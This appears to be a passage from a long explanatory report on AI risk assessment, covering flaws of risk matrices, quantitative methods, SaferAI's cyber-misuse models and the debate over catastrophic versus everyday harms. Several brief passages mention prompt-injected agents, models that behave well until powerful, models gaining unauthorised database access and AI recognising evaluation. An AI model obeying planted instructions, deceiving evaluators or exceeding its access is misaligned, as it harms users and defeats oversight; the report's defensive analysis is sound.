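Multiplying the ratings also distorts the scores. Ratings are ranks, so a 4 is higher than a 2 but not necessarily twice as high. Suppose each step up in rating meant a tenfold increase in likelihood or impact. Risks rated 1 × 5, 3 × 3 and 5 × 1 would then have about the same expected loss but scores of 5, 9 and 5. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists this kind of arithmetic among 24 problems with risk matrices.

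A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Krisper retells an example of Cox's that applies a US military standard to two fuel leaks. The first leak loses an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the second loses ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, but the ounce counts as negligible damage and the ten pounds as something worse, so the second leak gets the higher score. The first leak loses about 52 pounds a week, five times as much as the second.

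Cox shows that a matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe risks tend to be less likely. Suppose, for example, that a matrix with two bands on each side counts a likelihood above 50% as high and a loss above £500,000 as high. It rates a risk "low" if neither is high, "medium" if one is and "high" if both are.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
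|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | £100,000 | £70,000 | Medium |
| B | 40% | £400,000 | £160,000 | Low |
| C | 10% | £700,000 | £70,000 | Medium |

B is the largest risk but gets the lowest rating. Someone using the grid to choose between A and B would always pick the smaller risk, while a coin toss would pick the larger one half the time. Eight to Late (2009), a management blog that works through Cox's proof, points out that ranking errors can occur even when likelihood and impact are unrelated, and that they are more frequent when the two are negatively correlated.

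The pharmacy's register fits this pattern, because false refund claims are frequent and cheap while large leaks are rare and ruinous. Cox thought such negative correlation might be common in practice. Six years after his warning, *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* found little sign that people working in public health had acted on it.

### What a matrix is still good for

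Cox advised organisations to use risk matrices with caution and to explain the judgements built into them. In a passage that the publisher Wolters Kluwer quotes, he wrote that matrices can be very useful when probability and consequence rise together. Krisper recommends fully quantitative methods instead.

People who use risk matrices defend them as practical. *The risk matrix approach*, a paper on writing medical guidelines, describes a five-by-five grid as a concise way to weigh probability and impact together. The European Food Safety Authority's guidance adds that a grid gives an assessment structure and lets outsiders see how the assessor reached a rating, though different people can rate the same hazard very differently. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* notes that adding bands to improve resolution can make the final estimate less reliable when data are thin,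 and that some assessors avoid matrices altogether because the grids give a false impression of scientific rigour.

The grid has an advantage over a single expected loss because it shows likelihood and impact separately. The pharmacy could plan for a steady £900,000 a year in small frauds. A 0.9% annual chance of losing £100m has the same expected loss, but losing that much could close the business. It therefore makes sense for the pharmacy to keep both ratings in its register and leave out their product, which hides this difference.

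The pharmacy also shouldn't spend its security budget by working down a ranked list. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, shows that ranking can conflict with choosing the best set of measures when their benefits are uncertain and correlated. For example, the top two controls on the pharmacy's list might depend on the same login system, so the pharmacy would lose both if that system failed. A cautious manager would buy one of them and an unrelated control from further down the list.

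### Frequency, probability and harm

The alternative to a matrix is to estimate the parts of a risk separately and in real units. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying the frequency of the event that starts a chain, the probability that the whole chain then occurs, and the harm. The pharmacy's estimate for refund fraud has this form, with 1,500 attempts, a 40% chance of success and £30 of harm.

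For a longer chain, the assessor estimates the chance of each step, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded, and multiplies the chances. Suppose a planted instruction reaches the pharmacy's agent 50 times a year, the agent obeys it 10% of the time, and the application's check then fails 2% of the time. The expected number of leaks is 50 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. The 2% must be the check's failure rate against instructions that have already fooled the agent, which may be higher than its general failure rate.

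Nobody at the pharmacy knows these figures exactly, so a range reflects what the team knows better than a single number does. For fraud, the team might estimate 800 to 3,000 attempts a year, a success rate of 20% to 60%, and a cost of £25 to £40 per successful attempt. Multiplying the low figures gives £4,000 a year and multiplying the high ones gives £72,000, but both extremes are very unlikely. If each true value has a 5% chance of being below its low estimate, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are below is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

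Monte Carlo simulation uses estimated ranges to work out how likely losses of different sizes are. A computer draws a random value from the range for each factor, with more likely values coming up more often, and multiplies the values to get one possible year's loss. After many thousands of draws, the team can see how often the loss exceeds any given amount. It can then tell the head of finance that there is, say, a one-in-twenty chance of losing more than a certain sum in a year, which is easier to act on than a score of 5.

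Security teams already have a method of this kind, called Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). It divides a cyber risk into how often an attacker acts, how likely the attack is to succeed and how much is lost if it succeeds. It estimates a range for each and combines the ranges by simulation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls FAIR the most mature attempt to apply actuarial methods to cyber risk. However, its designers had human attackers in mind, and some FAIR-style models treat their parts as independent or nearly so.

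It is often wrong to assume that safeguards fail independently, because one cause can weaken several at once. A Bayesian network is a diagram that can represent such shared causes. Each node is an event or a state, each arrow runs from an influence to what it affects, and each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its influences. Suppose that a rushed software update is in place 10% of the time. During that time, the agent has a 50% chance of obeying a planted instruction, and the application's check has a 50% chance of failing. At other times, each chance is 5%.

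Averaged over the year, each safeguard fails 9.5% of the time, so an analyst who assumes independence will put the chance of both failing at about 0.9%. The network gives 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.05², or 2.7%, about three times as much. It also shows that if the check fails one day, the chance that a rushed update is in place rises from 10% to 53%, so the team should look at the agent as well.

Jackson and colleagues note that the tables in these networks can grow exponentially, which makes large networks unwieldy. They also note that an ordinary network can't represent feedback, such as attackers changing tactics after a defence works.

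### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published the most detailed attempt so far to apply these ideas to AI. The group also produced Touzet and colleagues' argument that capability scores do not measure risk. The December 2025 method has six steps.

1. **Choose the scenarios.** The assessors combine kinds of attacker, target and method of attack, which in the cyber case gives 560 combinations, and keep a few representative ones.
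2. **Build a risk model for each scenario.** A risk model is a chain of events from hazard to harm with an estimate attached to each step. SaferAI's models also include the number of attackers, each attacker's attempts per year and the damage from a success.
3. **Estimate the baseline.** This is the risk when attackers get no real help from AI.
4. **Choose key risk indicators.** These are measurable signs that a risk is changing, and SaferAI uses scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
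5. **Estimate the uplift.** Experts judge how each figure would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A Monte Carlo simulation runs through a Bayesian network and produces a range for the total harm.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. These range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state, and include data theft, sales of stolen logins, denial of service, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks. Murray and colleagues express all harm in dollars for simplicity, although they acknowledge that attacks on infrastructure can kill people.

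### One baseline, worked through

The published baseline for ransomware attacks on small firms starts with about 700 criminal affiliates, the people who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. The assessors narrow these to ten groups with the right size, targets and methods, using survey figures where they exist and assumptions otherwise.

| Quantity | Most likely | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
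|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts by each group in a year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | A separate range for each of nine steps |
| Ransom, averaged over victims who pay and those who don't | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Victim's cost of recovery | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5m |

The most likely value for the chance of success at each of the nine steps is between 50% and 90%, and multiplying these nine values gives the 6.4%. The total is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8m, or about $102m a year.

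Murray and colleagues checked this against an outside figure. If everyone in the trade earned ransoms at the rate the model implies, the total would be about $600m a year. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813m in 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but the comparison tests only the ransoms, which make up a fifth of the estimated damage.

The number of attempts is less well supported. The assessors estimated it in three ways, getting 150 from how much work a group can do, 350 from past successes and 400 from the income a group needs. The two higher estimates assume a success rate of about 10%. With the model's own success rate of 6.4%, the same reasoning gives roughly 550 and 625 attempts, both above the top of the published range. Readers can find this inconsistency because the assumptions are published, but a matrix rating of "4 for likelihood" would have hidden it.

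The $102m also comes from multiplying most likely values, which understates the average when the ranges extend further above those values than below them. SaferAI models such quantities with a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If we treat the published ranges as limits, the mean number of groups is 13.5 instead of 10, and the mean number of attempts is 229 instead of 200. Together, these changes raise the total number of attacks by about 55%.

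### The expert panel and the AI estimators

To measure AI's capabilities, Murray and colleagues chose two of the 24 cybersecurity benchmarks they reviewed. Cybench consists of 40 hacking exercises from competitions, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither suits every step of an attack. For example, the ransomware model uses Cybench to estimate success in extortion, because the benchmark's cryptography tasks give some indication of how well an attacker can encrypt files, but Murray and colleagues concede that the fit is poor.

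No data connect a benchmark score to the success of real attacks, so the assessors used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability judgements. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each quantity and each level of AI capability, each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by skilled forecasters and gave a second set of estimates. A single ransomware model required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, so the panel covered only that model.

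The experts agreed more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some of this is expected, since probabilities can't exceed 100% but quantities have no such limit. One expert gave a figure one-third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Nine volunteers are also too few to show what cybersecurity specialists in general believe.

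For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made the estimates instead of experts. The assessors gave it five professional profiles, such as the leader of a team that tests companies' defences, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. On the ransomware model, where comparison was possible, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. When the ransomware model combined these estimates, the increase in total risk based on the human panel's figures was in places more than ten times the increase based on the AI's.

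The AI estimators sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although their instructions stated that the attacker's AI could do both. This is a logical error whatever the true figures are. Jackson and colleagues also worry that AI systems are being used to estimate the risk from systems of the same kind. They expect this problem to become more serious as models get better at recognising when someone is evaluating AI.

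### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, attackers with the best AI of October 2025 were estimated to cause more damage than attackers without AI. The expected damage from phishing by amateurs rose the most. When the assessors assumed an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the estimates rose significantly further. The factors driving the increase varied by scenario, and skilled attackers did not consistently gain more than unskilled ones.

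Expected damage fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms, partly because the estimators thought AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more even ranges than the baseline, which removed some high values and so lowered the mean.

The ranges are very wide. For ransomware against small firms, with the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates run from $8.8m a year at the 5th percentile to $1.75bn at the 95th, a factor of about 200. The most likely value, $103m, is close to the $102m baseline, but the two aren't comparable because the baseline comes from plain multiplication, not the simulation.

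Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and describe the models' weaknesses. The models assume that attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous capabilities and leave out any improvement in defences, which would make the estimates too high. Other weaknesses would make them too low. The ranges describe uncertainty about averages, so they tend to miss rare, extremely damaging attacks, and the method cannot represent entirely new kinds of attack. The models also estimate the number of attackers separately from the chance of success, so they miss any tendency for the two to rise together, which would raise the average damage. Nobody knows which group of errors is larger.

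Another weakness is that the AI systems in the study are now more than a year old. The estimates for an AI that solves every benchmark task are probably more relevant today. But all models that solve every task get the same estimate, however capable they are.

Murray and colleagues expect the method to extend to biological and other weapons, loss of control of AI systems and harmful manipulation. They do not claim that it extends to bias, job losses or other harms that build up gradually. It therefore covers misuse and sudden disasters better than many of the ordinary harms in an employer's or a pharmacy's risk register.

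### What the 2026 workshop left open

In a September 2026 paper, Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance to list what such models still lack. The paper covers catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control. Several of its authors work at SaferAI, so its criticisms come partly from people who build such models and want them to succeed.

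Validating the scores is the hardest problem. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Even in cybersecurity, where attacks happen daily, records of losses differ widely between sources and seldom show whether an attacker used AI. Attacks made without AI are also becoming harder to find, which leaves less of a baseline for comparison.

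The participants proposed two checks, though neither establishes that the total is right. An analyst can vary one input at a time and see whether the conclusion changes, to find where an error would matter. Researchers can also test a single link in the chain by giving novice hackers a task, some with AI and some without, and comparing the difference in their results with the risk model's estimate for that step.

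The workshop also discussed how detailed a model should be. Dividing a chain into more steps makes it easier to see which step to defend, but each added step needs another estimate, and the number of possible correlations between estimates grows even faster. Going from five estimates to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from 10 to 45. Many of these correlations are probably real, because AI capabilities tend to improve together. The participants doubted that current data justify very complex models, and warned that detail can create a false sense of accuracy.

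Scoring a set of chosen scenarios leaves out the risk from all the others. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods therefore give something like a lower bound on total risk. A lower bound can help a company decide which defence to build first, but showing that a system is safe enough to release requires an upper bound.

Jackson and colleagues favour building several models with different assumptions and comparing them, as climate scientists do. If the models give different estimates of the damage but all show that one safeguard does more good than another, a decision-maker can still choose the better safeguard. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models share data or experts, as they often will in a field this small. The participants also wanted modellers to keep a list of their assumptions and to update a model when evidence changes, such as after the release of a much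 more capable AI, rather than only at fixed dates. The pharmacy's review triggers follow the same principle.

### False precision and vague words

Readers may mistake a figure such as $102m a year for a measurement and forget the guesses behind it. The summary of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study misled people in this way, even though the study used far better data on pumps and valves than anyone has on criminals with AI. Aviation regulators can require that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours, but AI assessors have nothing like the engineering evidence that makes such a requirement workable.

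Vague words avoid false precision, but they make a prediction almost impossible to prove wrong. If a developer predicts that its model will "significantly" increase cybercrime, any outcome could fit. Murray and colleagues point out that if forecasters predict a tenfold rise in damage and damage stays flat, they have to re-examine their model. One of their ransomware models predicts that attacks per criminal group will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench, enough for firms that track cybercrime to notice. Defences and AI systems would be changing at the same time, which would make the result harder to interpret, but a matrix score can't be tested at all.

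Broad numerical bands are a middle option between verbal ratings and precise estimates. Murray and colleagues describe a scale, proposed by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), whose levels span whole orders of magnitude, with defined odds for each level of likelihood. Such bands still lose detail, but they are specific enough that later events could contradict them, and they don't imply more accuracy than the evidence allows.

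For an organisation like the pharmacy, the separate estimates behind a risk score are often more useful than the total. Suppose customers ask the agent 300 questions a day about doses, and in 5,000 test questions it states a wrong dose 20 times, or 0.4%. That implies about 440 wrong answers a year. The team doesn't know how many customers would act on a wrong answer without reading the leaflet, and guesses between 1% and 10%, so between 4 and 44 people a year would take a wrong dose. The tests narrow the error rate to within a factor of about two and a half, while the guess about customers' behaviour spans a factor of ten. The pharmacy would therefore learn more by phoning a sample of customers than by running another 5,000 tests.

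## The argument for starting from everyday uses instead of mass-casualty scenarios

The pharmacy can estimate how many customers will take a wrong dose because it can count answers and phone customers. Nobody can use this method to estimate how often AI will help someone carry out a biological attack. Yet lawmakers and frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have organised much of their formal risk work around such events. Critics want assessors to start with the ways people already use AI.

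### The focus the critics object to

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now defines the term in almost the same way. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed the final wording in March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

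Under both laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
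- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers only a "single incident", so a health chatbot whose wrong answers killed one person a week would not meet it, even though 52 people would die in a year. A dosing system that killed 60 patients through one faulty update would probably not meet it either, because honest mistakes are not on the list.

Neither legislature claimed that only catastrophes matter. The RAISE Act adds to developers' duties under other laws without replacing them. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy.

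The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is broader than the American laws and less tied to mass casualties, because it covers manipulation, which need not kill anyone. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers who sign the Code must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They are also expected to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

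In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI narrowed the categories it tracks from cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The framework covers only severe harm, meaning outcomes that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable and severe, was not possible with the tools of 2021, and is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

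OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not fit these criteria but did not say which one it fails. The last is a likely candidate, because damage from manipulation tends to build up over many conversations and campaigns. Most gradual harms would fail it for the same reason. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

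Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion. Some of the objections to dropping persuasion from the framework came from people who worry about catastrophe. The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* praised the first version for including persuasion and argued that OpenAI was still responsible for the risk, even though society also needed to respond to it.

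OpenAI brought manipulation back in its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet SB 53 and the EU Code. The framework lists harmful manipulation beside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. It sets out capability levels for the other three but calls OpenAI's approach to manipulation "exploratory". OpenAI also argues that monitoring a model after release may deal with manipulation better than testing it beforehand, which is close to what advocates of use-by-use work recommend.

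### The case for everyday uses

The case against this focus has five premises and a conclusion.

1. AI systems in everyday use are already harming people.
2. Organisations can measure many of these harms.
3. Each use has an owner who can change it.
4. The owner can test a control and see whether the harm falls.
5. Many of the same controls also obstruct worse outcomes.
6. Therefore, effort spent assessing actual uses usually prevents more harm than the same effort spent on mass-casualty scenarios.

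The conclusion compares two ways of spending the same effort, so it could be true even if catastrophes are a serious danger.

Versions of this view are common. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The best-known theoretical support comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a powerful but ordinary technology whose effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it. If that is right, they argue, systemic risks such as entrenched discrimination, mass job losses and the erosion of trust are "far more important" than catastrophic ones.

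Narayanan and Kapoor give the most detailed argument that ordinary controls also block worse outcomes. In their phishing example, an attacker might use AI to gather personal details from social media, pick targets and write each one a convincing email. The model that writes the email has no access to the attacker's plan, so it can't distinguish fraud from marketing. A developer who trains it to refuse such requests will either block legitimate users or miss the attacker. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, where they would concentrate on screening purchases of the necessary materials.

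They expect such controls to help against a misaligned AI too, meaning one that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. As a small example, the pharmacy's refund system enforces a daily limit whether a customer lies, a planted instruction takes over the agent, or the model acts on some aim of its own.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to catch many dangerous systems early through ordinary caution. They argue that a system has to perform well in less important decisions before an organisation trusts it with important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

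Their essay supports the numbered argument only in part, because the harms they rank highest are often hard to measure and have no single owner. They acknowledge that researchers still dispute how much harm social media recommendation algorithms do, whereas a car crash is comparatively easy to trace to a fault. An employer can record in its register that its CV tool marks down career breaks, but it can't easily see that hundreds of other employers rent the same model and reject the same applicants. Assessing each use separately can miss slow, society-wide harms as well as sudden disasters.

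People usually picture an existential catastrophe from AI as decisive, a single event such as a takeover by an uncontrollable AI. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that it could also be accumulative, with smaller harms usually treated as ethical or social policy issues building up until they pass a critical threshold. If so, reducing everyday harms also helps prevent catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI could worsen other existential risks. It proposes mechanisms for this but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later work.

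Narayanan and Kapoor note that the change of focus they recommend roughly matches a move from decisive to accumulative risk. Unlike Kasirzadeh, they blame the current path of capitalism more than hostile actors such as cyberattackers, and they think the resulting harms would be extremely serious but probably not existential.

### The reply

Someone who worries about catastrophe can accept that everyday harms are real, measurable and fixable and still reject starting from them. One reason is that ordinary risk management relies on surviving mistakes and learning from them. The pharmacy can repay a customer, and even after a fatal dosing error it can change its system to protect the next person. A correction after an engineered pandemic would come too late for the people it killed, and a large enough disaster might leave nobody to make one.

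A team that chooses its priorities from complaints and incident counts will also give no weight to harms that have never happened. OpenAI makes this point in a footnote to its Preparedness Framework, which says that experience with past deployments is good evidence about existing risks but warns that new ones may need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". Analysts can foresee such harms in outline, as the Reactor Safety Study did when it identified the main ingredients of the Three Mile Island accident four years before it happened.

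Mass-casualty risks are also difficult for a business like the pharmacy to own. Its register can only record that it relies on its supplier to assess whether the model could help someone attack many people. A thousand other businesses could correctly write the same line even if the supplier did nothing. An attacker could also bypass these businesses and use the developer's own chat service. The developer is the obvious owner of these risks, and Anthropic, for example, publishes risk reports on catastrophic harm.

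Controls for everyday uses overlap less with controls for mass-casualty scenarios than this argument suggests. A refund limit, for example, doesn't affect what a model can teach someone about pathogens. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats biosecurity as the most concrete of the catastrophic risks. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to screen purchases could reduce that risk, but screening first requires a threat model of a mass-casualty scenario, to work out which materials an attacker would need and how AI might help the attacker avoid it.

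Rare dangers also look less remote than they did. Singer and colleagues write that risks once considered hypothetical are now documented, and they mention models that found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. In April 2025 OpenAI stated that it had no model with "critical" capability, which in cybersecurity includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026, after a few days of tests, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule this out for its forthcoming model Astra. That doesn't establish that Astra has the capability, and a capability is still only a hazard. But an assessor who waited for yearly incident figures would have missed the change.

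The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further, disputing both the view that adoption will be slow and ordinary and the practice of setting speculative risks aside. Much of the disagreement is about how much warning people will get. If AI capabilities and uses spread slowly, small failures will expose most dangers before large failures occur. If capabilities jump, or if an AI behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise, the small failures may never happen.

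In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to a writer who agrees that AI's economic effects look normal so far but thinks that cyber and biological risks justify restricting what companies may release. They argue that such restrictions have serious downsides and that governments should invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They had warned in their earlier essay that restrictions could leave defenders without tools that determined attackers would build for themselves. They acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for resilience, and their approach protects people only if that changes.

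### What arithmetic can and can't settle

Suppose an AI-assisted attack that would kill a million people has a 0.01% chance of happening each year. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If the chance is 0.001%, the expected toll is 10. Now suppose, for comparison, that wrong answers from health chatbots kill 30 people a year. By expected deaths, the attack is the larger risk only if its chance is above 0.003% a year.

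An assessor can't learn from experience which side of that line the world is on. By the rule of three that the employer applied to its test CVs, an assessor would need 30,000 years without such an attack to be 95% confident that the annual chance was below 0.01%. The roughly four years since the release of ChatGPT rule out, with the same confidence, only annual chances above about 53%, and even that assumes the risk stayed constant while the models changed enormously. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of AI risk are a poor basis for policy because they lack a foundation like the actuarial data insurers use.

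An unknown probability differs from a low one, however. Imagine an assessor who is 90% sure that the true chance of the attack is zero and otherwise thinks it is 0.1% a year. The average is 0.01%, so the expected toll is again 100 deaths a year, although the assessor thinks there is probably no danger. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by a speculative risk, where people don't know whether the true risk is zero and further research might tell them. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers put its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, and later measurements resolved the question.

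On the assessor's figures, research that settled the matter would change the expected toll from 100 deaths a year to either zero or 1,000, so it is valuable before anyone knows the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat gathering evidence as a goal in itself. They and their critics disagree mainly about what to do until the evidence is in. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies to the *Nature* editorial by arguing from general principles of risk management that a larger possible disaster needs less evidence before it deserves attention.

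An assessor who relied on expected deaths alone could put almost any imagined disaster at the top of the list. An event that would kill all eight billion people alive matches the 30 chatbot deaths at an annual chance of about 1 in 270 million, and nobody can distinguish a chance that small from zero.

The size of a risk also doesn't show how much good an extra pound would do. For example, the same budget might either halve the chatbot deaths or cut the chance of the attack by a tenth.

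| Use of the budget | Expected deaths prevented a year if the attack's chance is 0.01% | If it is 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the chatbot deaths | 15 | 15 |
| Cut the attack's chance by a tenth | 10 | 1 |
| Cut the attack's chance by half | 50 | 5 |

With the weaker cut, the chatbot work prevents more expected deaths in both columns, even where the attack is the larger risk. With the stronger cut, the result again depends on the unknown probability of the attack. The chatbot work might also slightly reduce the chance of the attack, but a 1% reduction would prevent at most one more expected death a year, so the overlap between controls matters only where it is substantial. The team can check its estimate for the chatbots by counting errors before and after the change, but the figures for the attack are guesses.

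Comparing risks by expected deaths also counts a steady toll and a rare disaster as equally bad if their averages match, just as expected loss did with the pharmacy's small frauds and its ruinous leak. A society can keep its hospitals running while 100 people a year die in separate accidents, but it might not be able to after a million deaths in one season. That is a reason to give the attack extra weight, though how much is a value judgement that more data won't settle.

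### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics often add that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on individuals. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, as a source of immediate harm or as beneficial, then reported their concerns. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Overall, people worried more about the present problems than about catastrophe.

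Hoes was apparently not trying to defend talk of extinction. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes her announcement that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The large sample and repeated experiments make the result fairly strong evidence about individual opinion. But a few headlines are much less exposure than years of press coverage, and worried members of the public don't allocate research grants or draft laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the finding leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

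One version of the distraction argument holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment and may also have caused the talk of extinction. It adds that more investment would not necessarily make anyone neglect present harms, which companies have reason to care about because those harms damage their brands. The paper accepts that technology executives who oppose regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from current problems.

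OpenAI's decision on persuasion comes closer to the evidence the dispute needs, because it concerns an institution's formal priorities. The company set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and persuasion, a less sudden harm, then dropped out of the process. OpenAI says it still studies persuasion and investigates misuse, but without staffing or spending figures from before and after the change, outsiders can't tell whether that work shrank or only moved.

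There is also some evidence that everyday harms are a better way to interest the public in AI risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, whereas warnings of extinction have not produced lasting engagement. Some of the team work for campaigning and communications organisations, and people who become concerned may not act. Still, the finding suggests that attention to everyday harms could help people who want governments to act on the larger ones.

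### Both kinds of risk in one register

An organisation can record both frequent, modest harms and rare, enormous ones in the same columns of a risk register, although the entries look very different.

| | Wrong dosage advice | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The pharmacy's superintendent pharmacist | A named executive at the model's developer |
| Evidence | Test questions, complaints and calls to customers | Capability tests, experiments with novices and expert judgement |
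| Likelihood | Between 4 and 44 people a year take a wrong dose | A very broad range, with its assumptions written beside it |
| Review trigger | One customer reports a wrong dose | Tests suggest that the model could help a novice create a known biological threat |
| Action if the trigger occurs | Correct the help library or withdraw the answer | Withhold the model until safeguards are in place |

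The trigger and action in the right-hand column follow OpenAI's rules for a "high" biological capability. Neither depends on an estimate of how likely an attack is, so the developer can commit to them while experts still disagree. The pharmacy can't copy this row, but it can write something more useful in its own row than that it relies on its supplier. It could name the developer's published assessment, record the date someone last read it, and require a new review whenever the developer announces that a model has crossed one of its thresholds.

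The scores could still undo this work. On the pharmacy's five-by-five matrix, a rare attack that killed a million people would score 1 × 5, the same as refund fraud at 5 × 1, and could drop off the short list that senior managers see. Ranking by impact alone, as Microsoft advises, would always put the attack first, ahead of problems the organisation is far better placed to fix. An organisation that keeps both kinds of risk in its register therefore has to decide separately how much to spend on each, and explain why.

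## Experiments on the people and tools that identify risks

If nobody identifies a risk, it doesn't enter the register and cannot be scored or budgeted for. Researchers have tested several ways of helping people identify risks, usually by giving different groups the same system and comparing the threats they list. These studies often measure precision, the share of listed threats that are real, and recall, the share of real threats that are listed. A team can raise its recall by listing everything it can think of, but this usually lowers its precision.

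### Two ways of applying STRIDE

The pharmacy's team used STRIDE-per-element, checking each element of its diagram against STRIDE's six categories. In STRIDE-per-interaction, a team instead examines each exchange, such as the application sending a prompt to the supplier's model, and asks what could go wrong. This variant has a larger table of possible threats and, according to its documentation, is more suitable for experts.

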